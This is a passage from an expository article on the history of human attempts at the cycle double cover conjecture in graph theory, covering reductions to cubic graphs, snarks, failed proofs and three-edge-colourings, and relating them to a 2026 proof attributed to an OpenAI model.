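# Earlier Human Approaches to the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture and Their Relation to the 2026 AI Proof

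## The conjecture and the words needed to state it

The cycle double cover conjecture is a statement in graph theory, the part of mathematics that studies networks of points joined by lines. It says that one can choose a list of closed loops in a network so that each line belongs to exactly two of them, provided the network has no line whose removal would break it apart. Such a line makes the list impossible. Mathematicians published the conjecture in the 1970s. Over the following decades they proved it for many kinds of network, and proved weaker statements for all the networks it applies to. The conjecture became a theorem in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a proof about two pages long that its language model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had found.

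### Cycles, bridges and double covers

A *graph* consists of finitely many points, called *vertices*, and lines, called *edges*, that each join two vertices. Only the pattern of connections matters, so moving the points or bending the lines does not change the graph. Several parallel edges may join the same two vertices. A *cycle* is a closed loop that visits no vertex twice. Two parallel edges form a cycle of length two, but going out along an edge and back along the same edge does not count as a cycle. One tempting proof of the conjecture fails for this reason.

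A *cycle double cover*, or double cover for short, is a list of cycles in which every edge of the graph occurs exactly twice. The list may repeat a cycle, and for some graphs it must. A triangle contains only one cycle, so its only double cover is that cycle listed twice.

A *bridge* is an edge whose removal disconnects its part of the graph. Suppose that an edge joins u to v and lies on some cycle. The rest of the cycle is a second route from u to v, so removing the edge cuts nothing off, and the edge is no bridge. A bridge therefore lies on no cycle at all, and no list of cycles can cover it even once. The converse holds too. If an edge between u and v is not a bridge, some route from u to v survives its removal, and the shortest such route closes up with the edge to form a cycle. So in a graph without bridges, a *bridgeless* graph, every edge lies on at least one cycle. The conjecture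 is that this is enough:

> Every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

Choosing a cycle through each edge of a bridgeless graph covers the graph, but some edges may end up in three of the chosen cycles, or in ten. The difficulty is in making every edge lie in exactly two.

The graph K4 has four vertices, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and six edges, one between every two vertices. It contains four triangles: 123, 124, 134 and 234. The edge 12 lies in exactly two of them, 123 and 124. Each of the other edges also lies in exactly two, so the four triangles form a double cover. They are the faces of a tetrahedron. K4 has a second double cover, which Oum (2026) mentions in passing in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*. It consists of the three cycles that go through all four vertices: 1-2-3-4, 1-2-4-3 and 1-3-2-4. Each edge is missing from exactly one of these cycles, so it lies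 in the other two. K4 has no other double cover, because the cycle lengths must add up to twelve, twice the number of edges, and only four triangles or three cycles of length four will do that.

### Even subgraphs

Proofs about double covers usually work with *even subgraphs* and rarely build the cycles one at a time. An even subgraph is a set of edges that meets every vertex an even number of times, possibly zero. Every cycle is an even subgraph, since it meets each vertex either twice or not at all. Two triangles that share a single vertex, called a "bowtie", form an even subgraph but not a cycle, because four edges meet at the shared vertex.

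Every even subgraph splits into cycles that share no edges. To find one, one can start along any edge of the subgraph and keep walking without using an edge twice. Each new vertex has an unused edge leading out, because an even number of edges meet there and the walk has used only one. The graph is finite, so the walk eventually returns to a vertex it has already visited, and the stretch between the two visits is a cycle. Removing that cycle leaves an even number of edges at every vertex, so one can repeat the procedure until no edges are left.

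A list of even subgraphs in which every edge occurs exactly twice therefore gives a cycle double cover, because each even subgraph can be split into cycles and every edge still occurs twice. Hušek and Šámal (2026) point out in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* that using even subgraphs instead of cycles does not affect whether a cover exists, but does change the number of covers. A *k-cycle double cover* consists of at most k even subgraphs, each of which may split into many cycles.

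Zhang explains in *Circuit Double Cover of Graphs*, the standard monograph on the subject, that much of the literature on covers and flows uses "cycle" for an even subgraph, a habit that comes from matroid theory. These works use "circuit" for a closed loop that visits no vertex twice. Zhang avoids "cycle" altogether, which is why the conjecture is also called the circuit double cover conjecture.

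Even subgraphs also let the problem be restated in a form closer to algebra. If each even subgraph in the list has its own colour, and each edge is labelled with the colours of the two subgraphs that contain it, then every edge has a pair of different colours, and each colour occurs an even number of times at every vertex. Conversely, any such labelling gives a double cover, because the edges with a given colour form an even subgraph. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, calls the labelling an edge-bicolouring. In K4, for example, let the triangle that misses vertex i have colour i. The three edges at vertex 1 then have the pairs {3,4}, {2,4} and {2,3}, so colours 2, 3 and 4 each occur twice. One can therefore find a double cover by looking for edge labels that satisfy a condition at each vertex separately, without referring to cycles.

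### Graphs in the plane, and one that does not fit there

The conjecture is easy to prove for *planar* graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossings. *The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Greenhill, 2005), an article for general readers, traces the question to this case. If we draw a connected bridgeless planar graph without crossings and cut the paper along its edges, the pieces are the *faces* of the drawing, including the large outer one. Every edge lies on a cycle, and a cycle separates its inside from its outside, so the two sides of the edge belong to different faces. If we then walk once around the border of each face, the walks together use every edge exactly twice, once from each side, and no single walk uses an edge twice.

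A walk around a face may still pass through a vertex more than once. In the bowtie, both triangles border the outer face, and the walk around it goes through their shared vertex twice. Such a walk traces an even subgraph, so it can be split into cycles. In the bowtie, this lists each triangle twice, once from its inner face and once from the outer face. If a graph has several pieces, the same method works on each piece.

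K4 is planar, and its four triangles are the faces of a drawing. The Petersen graph is not planar, and it is the example on which ideas about double covers usually have to prove themselves. It has ten vertices and fifteen edges. Label the outer vertices 0 to 4 and the inner vertices 0′ to 4′, and calculate with the labels modulo 5, so that 4 + 1 is 0. The edges are of three kinds:

- five outer edges, from i to i+1, which form a pentagon
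- five spokes, from i to i′
- five inner edges, from i′ to (i+2)′, which form a five-pointed star

This graph cannot be drawn in the plane without edges crossing. By Euler's formula, such a drawing of a connected graph with 10 vertices and 15 edges would have 15 − 10 + 2 = 7 faces. Every cycle in the graph has at least five edges, so the seven faces would need at least 35 edge sides in total, but 15 edges with two sides each provide only 30.

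The Petersen graph has a double cover all the same. Take the outer pentagon together with the five cycles that run through i, i+1, (i+1)′, (i+3)′, i′ and back to i, one for each i:

- 0, 1, 1′, 3′, 0′
- 1, 2, 2′, 4′, 1′
- 2, 3, 3′, 0′, 2′
- 3, 4, 4′, 1′, 3′
- 4, 0, 0′, 2′, 4′

Each of these five cycles contains one outer edge, two spokes and two inner edges. The outer edge from i to i+1 occurs in the cycle that starts at i and in the outer pentagon. The spoke at i occurs in the cycles that start at i−1 and i. The inner edge from i′ to (i+2)′ occurs in the cycles that start at i−1 and i+2. For example, the edge from 0′ to 2′ is in the last cycle and the third. Every edge therefore occurs exactly twice, which matches the total count, since six cycles of length five make 30 = 2 × 15.

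Both K4 and the Petersen graph are *cubic*, meaning that exactly three edges meet at every vertex. Most of what follows concerns cubic graphs, because a proof for them yields a proof for all graphs. They are also convenient to work with. An even subgraph of a cubic graph has either two edges or none at each vertex, so it is a collection of separate cycles and can be split into cycles in only one way.

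### Why doubling the edges is not a proof

A short but flawed argument seems to prove the conjecture. Greenhill works through it, and Zhang sets finding the mistake as an exercise. Replacing every edge of the graph with two parallel copies gives every vertex an even number of edges. The doubled graph therefore splits into cycles that together use each copy once. Merging each pair of copies back into one edge then seems to give cycles that use each original edge twice.

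The argument fails because the two copies of an edge are parallel, so they form a cycle of length two in the doubled graph. In the original graph, this "cycle" is a walk along an edge and back. The splitting procedure can pair every edge with its own copy, leaving a decomposition that contains no cycle of the original graph. Even without finding this mistake, one can tell that the argument is wrong because it never uses the absence of bridges. It would apply equally to a graph with a single edge, which has no double cover.

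Removing cycles one at a time from the doubled graph can fail even after several valid choices. Greenhill's example is K4 on the vertices a, b, d and e, with an extra path from b through c and f to e. It has nine edges, so the doubled graph has eighteen. Remove the cycle a-b-c-f-e-d, then the triangle a-b-d, then the cycle b-c-f-e-d. All three are cycles of the original graph, but the four edges that remain are two copies of ae and two copies of be, which contain no cycle of the original graph. Other choices succeed. For example, the cycles a-b-e-d, b-c-f-e, a-b-d-e and a-d-b-c-f-e together use each of the nine edges twice.

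The conjecture requires a way to split the doubled graph in which no edge pairs with its own copy. Mistaking a closed walk that repeats an edge for a cycle is common enough that OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* includes an instruction to check every candidate proof for this error.

### Who posed the question

George Szekeres first published the question in *Polyhedral decompositions of cubic graphs* (1973), while looking for a new formulation of the four colour problem. He used "polyhedral decomposition" to mean a list of circuits that together use each edge of a cubic graph exactly twice, and he posed as an open question whether every bridgeless cubic graph has one. Paul Seymour independently stated the conjecture for all bridgeless graphs in *Sums of circuits* (1979).

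Between the two, in 1978, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh asked in *Covering a graph by circuits* whether every bridgeless graph has a list of cycles that uses each edge once or twice. This is equivalent to asking for a list that uses each edge exactly twice. If a list of the first kind exists, its cycles use the edges at any vertex an even number of times in total, because each cycle contributes zero or two. The edges covered twice contribute an even amount, so the number of edges at the vertex covered only once must also be even. The edges covered once therefore form an even subgraph, and adding it to the list covers every edge exactly twice.

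Possibly none of these authors was the first to think of the conjecture. In 1987 the graph theorist Herbert Fleischner asked W. T. Tutte where it came from. Tutte replied on 22 July that he too had failed to find an original reference, and that he thought it was "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". He did not remember referring to it in his own writings, and said the nearest he had come was a 1948 paper that gave double covers for cubic graphs with a three-edge-colouring. Some time before 2010, Fleischner asked Cun-Quan Zhang how long the conjecture had been open. Zhang guessed about thirty years, and Fleischner took out Tutte's letter.

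Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, prints the letter in full and concludes from it that the problem has been open for at least 80 years. He is objecting to the figure of 50 years in the press, which appears in the headlines of Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Fifty years is about right for the time since publication. Tutte's letter is good evidence that the question is older, but it contains no date for the conjecture, and 80 years would put it slightly before the 1948 paper. Tutte may have had the general question in mind when he wrote that paper, or he may have noticed the connection afterwards; the letter is consistent with both. For a closely related and stronger conjecture, about drawings on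 surfaces, Zhang's own book gives the mid-1960s as a possible date and Tutte as a possible source. The safest conclusion is that the question circulated for some unknown time before 1973. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* cites the letter when naming Tutte among those who posed the problem, but the letter does not quite support this, because Tutte did not claim to have posed it.

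OpenAI announced the proof on 10 July 2026. Scientific American reported that the announcement was timed to the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the announcement, 64 copies of the model working in parallel produced the proof in just under an hour. OpenAI credits the mathematics entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof starts from a theorem that Kilpatrick and Jaeger proved independently in the 1970s. It states that the edges of any bridgeless graph can be labelled with three-bit vectors such as 101, never 000, so that the labels at each vertex add up to 000 when added bit by bit without carrying. For cubic graphs, the proof then uses linear algebra to replace the vector on each edge with a pair of vectors, so that at every vertex each vector occurs in two of the pairs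 or in none. These pairs give a double cover.

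## Reduction to cubic graphs and the hunt for a smallest counterexample

A common way to attack a conjecture like this one is to study a smallest counterexample. Suppose the conjecture is false, and let G be a bridgeless graph with the fewest edges among those that have no double cover. Every bridgeless graph with fewer edges than G then has a double cover. This lets one rule out features of G one at a time, by showing that a graph with a given feature can be turned into a smaller bridgeless graph, and that a double cover of the smaller graph can be converted into one of the original. If G had such a feature, it would have a double cover, which is a contradiction. Ruling out enough features to leave no possible graph would prove the conjecture.

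The early steps of this programme reduce the conjecture to cubic graphs, and the 2026 proof relies on them. Researchers worked on the later steps for decades without completing them.

### From arbitrary graphs to cubic ones

Oum gives the full reduction. Shrinking a graph can produce a *loop*, an edge that joins a vertex to itself, so the argument allows loops and counts each as a cycle of length one. G has no loops, because if it had one, we could delete the loop, take a double cover of the rest and add the loop twice. G is also connected, because otherwise each of its pieces would have a double cover, and together these would form a double cover of G.

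Next, removing two edges never disconnects G. Suppose that removing e₁ and e₂ splits G into two sides, A and B, and that e₁ joins a vertex a in A to a vertex b in B. *Contract* e₁, which means removing it and merging a and b into one vertex w. This creates no bridge, because every other edge still lies on a cycle. The smaller graph therefore has a double cover. In this graph, A and B meet only at w and along e₂, so a cycle that contains e₂ must also pass through w. Separating a and b again breaks that cycle at w, and inserting e₁ closes it. A cycle without e₂ stays on one side and remains a cycle. Two cycles in the list contain e₂, so e₁ also occurs exactly twice, and G has a double cover, which is a contradiction. If e₁ and e₂ are parallel, contracting e₁ turns e₂ into a loop, and two copies of the cycle formed by e₁ and e₂ replace the loop's two occurrences.

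Disconnecting G therefore takes at least three edges, a property called *3-edge-connectedness*. In particular, at least three edges meet at every vertex.

We still have to rule out a vertex v where four or more edges meet. We take two edges at v, leading to v₁ and v₂, and replace them with a single edge from v₁ to v₂. The new graph has one edge fewer than G, so it has a double cover unless the change has created a bridge. In that cover, we can replace each use of the new edge with the path from v₁ through v to v₂. A cycle may then pass through v twice, but its edges still form an even subgraph, which splits into cycles. So G has a double cover too.

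A bad choice of edges can create a bridge. Suppose that v has two edges into a part A of the graph and two into a part B, and that only one other edge, f, joins A to B. Bypassing v with the two edges into A makes f a bridge, because f is then the only connection between A and the rest of the graph. Fleischner's *splitting lemma* guarantees that a better choice exists. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be three edges at v whose removal leaves the graph connected. The lemma states that bypassing v with at least one of the pairs {e₁, e₂} and {e₂, e₃} gives a connected, bridgeless graph. In the example, if e₁ and e₂ lead into A and e₃ leads into B, then bypassing v with e₁ and e₂ creates a bridge, so by the lemma e₂ and e₃ are safe.

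G always has three suitable edges. If G stays connected without v, one edge is enough to attach v to the rest, which leaves at least three spare edges at v. If removing v leaves several pieces, each piece has at least three edges to v, because otherwise deleting one or two edges would disconnect G. Keeping one edge between v and each piece keeps G connected and leaves at least two spare edges per piece. In either case, any three of the spare edges are suitable.

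G is therefore cubic, meaning that exactly three edges meet at every vertex. If every cubic 3-edge-connected graph has a cycle double cover, then so does every bridgeless graph.

### Short cycles and small cuts

If a cubic graph has a three-edge-colouring, taking the colours two at a time gives a double cover. G must therefore be a *snark*, a bridgeless cubic graph without such a colouring. Replacing a small piece of G with something smaller gives further restrictions. The piece is *reducible* if a double cover of the smaller graph can always be turned into one of G, so a smallest counterexample cannot contain it.

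A triangle is reducible. Let x, y and z form a triangle in G, and let a, b and c be the edges that lead out of it from x, y and z. Shrink the triangle to a single vertex w, where a, b and c now meet. The result is a smaller bridgeless cubic graph, so it has a double cover. Each cycle through w uses two of the edges a, b and c. Say that p cycles use a and b, q cycles use b and c, and r cycles use c and a. Every edge occurs twice, so

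p + r = p + q = q + r = 2,

and therefore p = q = r = 1. Now put the triangle back. The cycle through a and b arrives at x and has to leave from y, so let it take the edge xy. In the same way, the cycle through b and c takes yz, and the cycle through c and a takes zx. Each edge of the triangle now occurs once, and adding the triangle itself to the list brings the count to two.

The equation p = q = r = 1 holds at every vertex of a cubic graph with a double cover. It also rules out any set of three edges that separates G into two sides with a cycle in each. Shrinking one side of G to a single vertex gives one graph, and shrinking the other side instead gives another. Both are bridgeless and smaller than G, so both have double covers. In each cover, exactly one cycle runs through each pair of the three edges. Joining the cycles that use the same pair gives a double cover of G.

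Cycles of length four take more work. Let 1, 2, 3 and 4 be the vertices of such a cycle, in order, and let the third edge at each vertex i lead to a vertex i′. Shrink the cycle to a single vertex with four edges, and use the splitting lemma on the edges to 1′, 2′ and 3′. It pairs 2′ safely with one of its neighbours, 1′ or 3′, and the two edges left over merge into one. After renumbering if necessary, the 4-cycle and its outgoing edges have given way to two new edges, 1′2′ and 3′4′. This smaller graph is bridgeless and has a double cover. Restoring the 4-cycle depends on how the cover uses the new edges:

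- If no cycle contains both new edges, then two cycles contain 1′2′ and two others contain 3′4′. Send the cycles through 1′2′ along 1′-1-2-2′ and 1′-1-4-3-2-2′, and those through 3′4′ along 3′-3-4-4′ and 3′-3-2-1-4-4′. Every edge of the 4-cycle then occurs twice.
- If exactly one cycle contains both new edges, replace them in that cycle with 1′-1-4-4′ and 2′-2-3-3′. Send the other cycle through 1′2′ along 1′-1-2-2′ and the other cycle through 3′4′ along 3′-3-4-4′. Every edge of the 4-cycle now occurs once, and adding the 4-cycle to the list completes the cover.
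- If two cycles contain both new edges, use 1′-1-2-2′ and 3′-3-4-4′ in one of them, and 1′-1-4-4′ and 2′-2-3-3′ in the other. Again every edge of the 4-cycle occurs once, and the 4-cycle itself supplies the second occurrence.

The rerouted cycles may turn into even subgraphs, which split into cycles as before.

The length of a graph's shortest cycle is its *girth*, so G has girth at least five. The number of cases grows quickly for longer cycles. According to Zhang's *Girth, embedding, small cover* (2012), a chapter of the monograph on double covers, Luis Goddyn first showed that a smallest counterexample has girth at least 7. McGuinness raised the bound to 8, and Goddyn raised it to 9 and announced 10. Huck raised it to 12 with the help of a computer search in *Reducible configurations for the cycle double cover conjecture* (2000), and this was still the best bound at the beginning of 2026.

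With girth 12, G would have at least 126 vertices. Moving outwards from the two ends of any edge, one reaches 2 new vertices from each end, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. All of these vertices are different, because a repeated vertex would create a cycle of length at most 11. Including the two ends, this gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 126 vertices.

Small cuts proved harder to eliminate. In *Cycle separating cuts in possible counterexamples to the cycle double cover*, Máčajová, Mazzuoccolo and Tabarelli (2026) studied sets of four edges that separate a smallest counterexample into two sides, each containing a cycle. A double cover gives each of the four edges a pair of colours, and these assignments fall into ten types. Each side of the cut allows some of these types. The two sides cannot have a type in common, since their covers would then fit together into a double cover of the whole graph.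 Replacing either side with one of a few tiny pieces gives a smaller graph, which must have a double cover, and this restricts the types further. Together, these restrictions rule out all but one of more than 2¹⁹ conceivable combinations. Máčajová and colleagues conjectured that neither side of the remaining combination can exist, but could not prove it. Their paper appeared six months before OpenAI's proof.

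### Snarks without short cycles

In 1980 François Jaeger and T. Swart conjectured that no snark has girth greater than six. Together with Goddyn's bound, this would have proved the cycle double cover conjecture, because a smallest counterexample would have to be a snark with girth at least 7.

Martin Kochol disproved their conjecture in 1996 by constructing snarks of arbitrarily large girth. His method, *superposition*, builds a large snark from a small one. *Girth, Oddness, and Colouring Defect of Snarks* (Karabáš, Máčajová and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the colours are the two-bit vectors 01, 10 and 11. Three of these add up to 00 exactly when they are all different, so a three-edge-colouring is the same as a labelling in which the three labels at every vertex add up to 00.

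Removing two non-adjacent vertices from a snark leaves a piece with six loose ends, in two groups of three. Suppose this piece has a three-edge-colouring. Adding up the labels around all its vertices counts every inner edge twice, so the inner edges cancel and the six loose ends add up to 00. The two groups must then have the same sum. This sum cannot be 00, because we could then put the two vertices back and have a three-edge-colouring of the snark.

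Such a piece can replace an edge of another snark, with the sum as that edge's label. Karabáš and colleagues start from the Petersen graph and replace four of its edges with such pieces. They also replace some vertices with larger pieces that connect the loose ends. The inflated graph is a snark, because if it had a three-edge-colouring, the sums would label the Petersen graph without using 00. That would be a three-edge-colouring of the Petersen graph, which has none. To eliminate short cycles, they choose the replaced vertices so that removing them would destroy every cycle, and they do the same inside the edge pieces. The replacements come from graphs of large girth, where any route from one loose end to another is long. This gives, for every g ≥ 5, infinitely many snarks of girth exactly g in which at least five edges must be removed to separate two cycles.

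Kochol's snarks did not disprove the cycle double cover conjecture, but they showed that no finite list of reducible pieces that each contain a cycle could complete the proof. For any such list, one of these snarks has girth greater than the length of the shortest cycle in each piece, so it contains none of the pieces.

Jaeger and Swart also conjectured that every snark has a cut of at most six edges whose removal separates two cycles. According to *Strictly critical snarks with girth or cyclic connectivity equal to 6* (2024), this conjecture was still open and "essentially intact" some 40 years later. Even if it were true, the programme would have had to eliminate cuts of four, five and six edges, and Máčajová and colleagues could not quite eliminate those of four.

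### All snarks with up to 36 vertices

Brinkmann, Goedgebeur and colleagues (2012), in *Generation and Properties of Snarks*, listed all 64,326,024 snarks with at most 36 vertices, counting only those of girth at least five in which at least four edges must be removed to separate two cycles. The search at 36 vertices alone took about 73 years of processor time.

Their program builds cubic graphs by *edge insertion*: it places a new vertex in the middle of each of two edges and joins the two new vertices. Hardly any of the graphs built this way are snarks. At 28 vertices, fewer than one in 200,000 cubic graphs of girth at least five is a snark. The program therefore checks in advance for insertions that cannot produce one. Suppose the smaller graph has a three-edge-colouring in red, blue and green, and both edges lie on the same cycle of alternating red and blue edges. The insertion adds two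 vertices to this cycle, so its length stays even and its edges can be recoloured to alternate between red and blue. Colouring the new edge green then gives a three-edge-colouring of the larger graph, which is therefore not a snark. At 28 vertices, a single colouring of the smaller graph rules out 85% of the possible insertions on average.

None of the listed snarks has girth greater than six, so Huck's theorem had already excluded them all as smallest counterexamples. The list was useful for testing stronger statements, such as Goddyn's conjecture that every cycle in a bridgeless graph belongs to some double cover. Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed the conjecture for all snarks with up to 36 vertices. Together with an earlier theorem of Hägglund and Markström, this result implies that a bridgeless cubic graph has a double cover whenever some cycle misses at most ten of its vertices.

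A smallest counterexample therefore had to have girth at least 12 and a longest cycle that misses at least 11 vertices. Nobody knew of a snark with both properties until *Cubic graphs with large circumference deficit* (2013) showed that, for every g, there is a snark of girth at least g in which every cycle misses at least g vertices. So the two restrictions together did not rule out all snarks.

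The search also refuted eight published conjectures. One, due to Jackson, concerned cubic graphs in which separating two cycles takes at least five edges. It stated that in every such graph except the Petersen graph, any set of cycles without common vertices is part of some double cover. Twelve snarks with 34 vertices are counterexamples, and no smaller ones exist. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that experience with the smallest snarks had partly misled the field. Uldis Celmins had proved that a smallest counterexample to the cycle double cover conjecture must be a *strong* snark, meaning that removing any edge and smoothing out its two ends still leaves a graph with no three-edge-colouring. The smallest strong snarks also have 34 vertices, and there are seven of that size.

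### Why one cannot simply put an edge back

The most obvious induction is to remove an edge from G, take a double cover of the rest and put the edge back. Let e be an edge from u to v. Removing e leaves two edges at u, which we merge into one edge f, and two at v, which we merge into one edge g. The smaller graph is bridgeless, because a bridge and e together would disconnect G, so it has a double cover.

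If some cycle in this cover contains both f and g, restoring e is easy. The ends of e divide that cycle into two arcs. Two new cycles, each consisting of e and one of the arcs, can then replace it. The new cover contains e twice and every other edge as often as before.

This does not work if no cycle contains both f and g. Because p = q = r = 1, one of the two cycles through f has to open at u so that both of its ends can continue into e, and one of the two cycles through g has to open at v in the same way. These cycles are different, so connecting their ends produces a single closed walk that goes around one of them, crosses e, goes around the other and comes back along e. The walk uses e twice, so it is not a cycle, and splitting it up only returns the two original cycles. The argument from doubled edges fails for the same reason. The induction hypothesis gives some double cover of the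 smaller graph, but not necessarily one in which a cycle contains both f and g.

Clarke (2014) attempted a proof of this kind in *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, using induction on the number of edges. The induction step was meant to rework a bridgeless graph's double cover to include any added edge. Seymour found a critical error in the proof of Theorem 3, and Clarke withdrew the paper. The withdrawal notice does not describe the error further.

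Goddyn's stronger conjecture would supply the cover that the induction needs, because some cycle of the smaller graph contains both f and g, and under the conjecture that cycle belongs to a double cover. But an induction that assumes the stronger conjecture for smaller graphs must also prove it for G. That means finding, for each cycle of G, a double cover that contains it, and the argument with the two arcs does not do this.

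Souza's *A Constructive Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (2012) strengthened the hypothesis further. Its Theorem 2 states that any set of cycles that share no edges belongs to some double cover. Souza planned to delete certain edges of the given cycles so that the remaining graph stayed bridgeless and contained a new set of cycles, extend the new set to a double cover by induction, and then restore the deleted edges. Lemma 9 was supposed to guarantee that one can always delete edges in this way without creating a bridge. David Eppstein's blog post *cycle double covers* (2012) reports that Souza found a problem with the lemma while trying to answer a question from Seymour, and that it was too early to tell whether the lemma could be repaired.

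The post also gives a counterexample to Theorem 2 itself, found by Andrew King, Tony Huynh and Sang-il Oum. It prescribes the outer pentagon and the inner star of the Petersen graph as cycles of the double cover. The remaining cycles would have to use each of these ten edges once more and each of the five spokes twice, for a total of 20 edge uses. Two of the remaining cycles would pass through each vertex, each using the spoke and one other edge, so every remaining cycle would alternate between spokes and other edges. Each spoke leads from the outside to the inside or back, so a cycle must use an even number of them, and its length would be a multiple of four. The graph has no cycles of length four and only ten vertices, so every remaining cycle would have length eight. But 20 is not a multiple of eight. Souza's theorem is therefore false, so repairing Lemma 9 could not have proved it.

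Fischer (2023), in *Constructive proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*, instead considered how the cycles continue along each edge. Only this can vary in a cubic graph, because every pair of edges at a vertex must occur in exactly one cycle. Two cycles enter an edge at one end and two leave it at the other, and there are two ways to match them, so a graph with m edges allows 2ᵐ choices. Each choice gives a set of closed walks that together use every edge twice. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that, for some choice, no walk uses an edge twice.

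Fischer tries to reach such a choice by switching the matching at one edge at a time. If a walk uses an edge twice in the same direction, switching there splits the walk into two and removes the fault. If the walk uses the edge in opposite directions, switching leaves a single walk that still uses it twice, so one has to make switches elsewhere. But a switch at an edge shared by two walks joins them into one walk that uses that edge twice. *On The Cycle Double Cover Problem* (2012) also presents a proof of both the conjecture and Goddyn's stronger version. Neither paper settled the question for other mathematicians, and Máčajová and colleagues still treated the conjecture as open in January 2026.

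The proof of July 2026 uses only the reduction to cubic graphs. OpenAI takes this reduction from a 1985 survey by Jaeger, then constructs a double cover of any bridgeless cubic graph without loops. The construction works whether or not the graph is a snark, and it assumes nothing about the graph's girth or cuts. Oum's version also uses the fact that disconnecting the graph requires removing at least three edges, but only to simplify the proof of the Kilpatrick and Jaeger theorem that the construction starts from.

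## Three-edge-colourings and graphs close to having one

A cubic graph with a three-edge-colouring has an obvious double cover. If the colours are red, blue and green, every vertex meets one edge of each colour. The red and blue edges together therefore meet each vertex twice and form an even subgraph, as do the blue and green edges, and the green and red edges. Each colour appears in two of these three subgraphs, so together they cover every edge exactly twice. In K4, where opposite edges have the same colour, the subgraphs are the three cycles of length four.

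For decades, researchers tried to stretch this construction to snarks that come close to having a colouring.

### Covers by three or four even subgraphs

The construction also runs backwards. In the 1985 survey, Jaeger showed that three properties of a cubic graph without loops are equivalent:

- It has a three-edge-colouring.
- It has a 3-cycle double cover.
- It has a 4-cycle double cover.

A colouring gives a 3-cycle double cover, as above, which also counts as a 4-cycle double cover.

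Conversely, three even subgraphs that together cover each edge exactly twice give a three-edge-colouring. Each edge is missing from exactly one subgraph, which determines the edge's colour. The three edges at a vertex are each covered twice, so the numbers of these edges in the three subgraphs add up to six. Each number is even and at most three, so all three must be two. Each subgraph therefore misses exactly one edge at the vertex, and the three edges get different colours.

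Getting from four even subgraphs to three uses the *symmetric difference* X △ Y of two sets of edges, which consists of the edges that lie in exactly one of them. The symmetric difference of two even subgraphs is again even. Given a double cover C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄, take

C₁ △ C₂, C₁ △ C₃, C₁ △ C₄.

An edge in C₁ and C₂ lies in C₁ △ C₃ and C₁ △ C₄ but not in C₁ △ C₂. An edge in C₂ and C₃ lies in C₁ △ C₂ and C₁ △ C₃ but not in C₁ △ C₄. The remaining cases are similar, so these three even subgraphs form a double cover. In K4, this turns the four triangles into the three cycles of length four.

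A double cover of a snark therefore needs at least five even subgraphs. The Petersen graph has a double cover by six cycles of length five. Any two of these cycles share an edge, so no two can belong to the same even subgraph, and this cover needs six even subgraphs. The Petersen graph also has a double cover by five even subgraphs, which appears below.

Szekeres proved that a cubic graph has a three-edge-colouring exactly when it has a double cover in which every cycle has even length. One direction follows from the same construction, since a cycle that alternates between two colours has even length. By the converse, every double cover of a snark contains an odd cycle. The criterion also gave Szekeres the new formulation of the four colour problem, which is equivalent to finding three-edge-colourings of all bridgeless planar cubic graphs.

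Tutte had gone further in one respect 24 years earlier, in *On the imbedding of linear graphs in surfaces* (1949), the paper mentioned in the letter to Fleischner. Tutte's covers have directions: the two cycles through an edge must run along it in opposite ways. Zhang restates the paper's two theorems for cubic graphs:

- A graph has a directed double cover by three even subgraphs exactly when it is *bipartite*, meaning that one can colour its vertices black and white so that every edge joins a black vertex to a white one.
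- A graph has a directed double cover by four even subgraphs exactly when it has a three-edge-colouring.

A bipartite cubic graph, with its vertices split into black and white, always has a three-edge-colouring, and this gives a directed double cover by three even subgraphs. In the red-blue cycles, red edges run from black to white and blue edges from white to black. In the blue-green cycles, blue runs from black to white and green from white to black, and in the green-red cycles, green runs from black to white and red from white to black. Each edge is then used once in each direction. Conversely, in any directed double cover by three even subgraphs, the cycles at a vertex lead from red to blue, from blue to green and from green to red, or they all go the other way round. A cycle that goes from red to blue at one end of a blue edge goes from blue to red at the other end. The same holds for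 the other colours, so the two ends of every edge have opposite patterns and the graph is bipartite.

K4 contains triangles, so it is not bipartite, and no choice of directions works for its three cycles of length four. Its four triangles do have suitable directions, namely clockwise around each face of the tetrahedron as seen from outside.

### Counting odd cycles

Each colour class of a three-edge-colouring is a *perfect matching*, a set of edges that meets every vertex exactly once. Removing one colour class leaves cycles that alternate between the other two colours, so every cycle has even length. Conversely, if removing some perfect matching leaves only even cycles, one can colour the matching green and the edges of each cycle alternately red and blue.

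Every bridgeless cubic graph has a perfect matching, and removing the matching's edges leaves a *2-factor*, a set of disjoint cycles that together cover all the vertices. The *oddness* of the graph is the smallest number of odd cycles that can be left this way. It is always even because a cubic graph has an even number of vertices. Graphs of oddness 0 are the three-edge-colourable ones, so snarks have oddness at least 2. The Petersen graph has oddness exactly 2, since removing the five spokes leaves two 5-cycles, the outer pentagon and the inner star.

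Graphs with a *Hamilton path*, a path that visits every vertex exactly once, are also close to having a colouring. Michael Tarsi proved in 1986 that every bridgeless graph with a Hamilton path has a 6-cycle double cover, and Goddyn gave a short proof in *Cycle double covers of graphs with Hamilton paths* (1989). In 1995 Huck and Kochol proved that every bridgeless cubic graph of oddness 2 has a 5-cycle double cover.

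For cubic graphs, Huck and Kochol's theorem includes Tarsi's. Let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ be the vertices in the order of the Hamiltonian path. Removing the perfect matching v₁v₂, v₃v₄, …, vₙ₋₁vₙ leaves disjoint cycles. Every vertex except v₁ and vₙ keeps one path edge and one other edge, so a cycle that avoids v₁ and vₙ alternates between the two kinds of edge and has even length. Only the cycles through v₁ and vₙ can be odd, and there are at most two of these, so the oddness is at most 2.

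### A double cover built around two odd cycles

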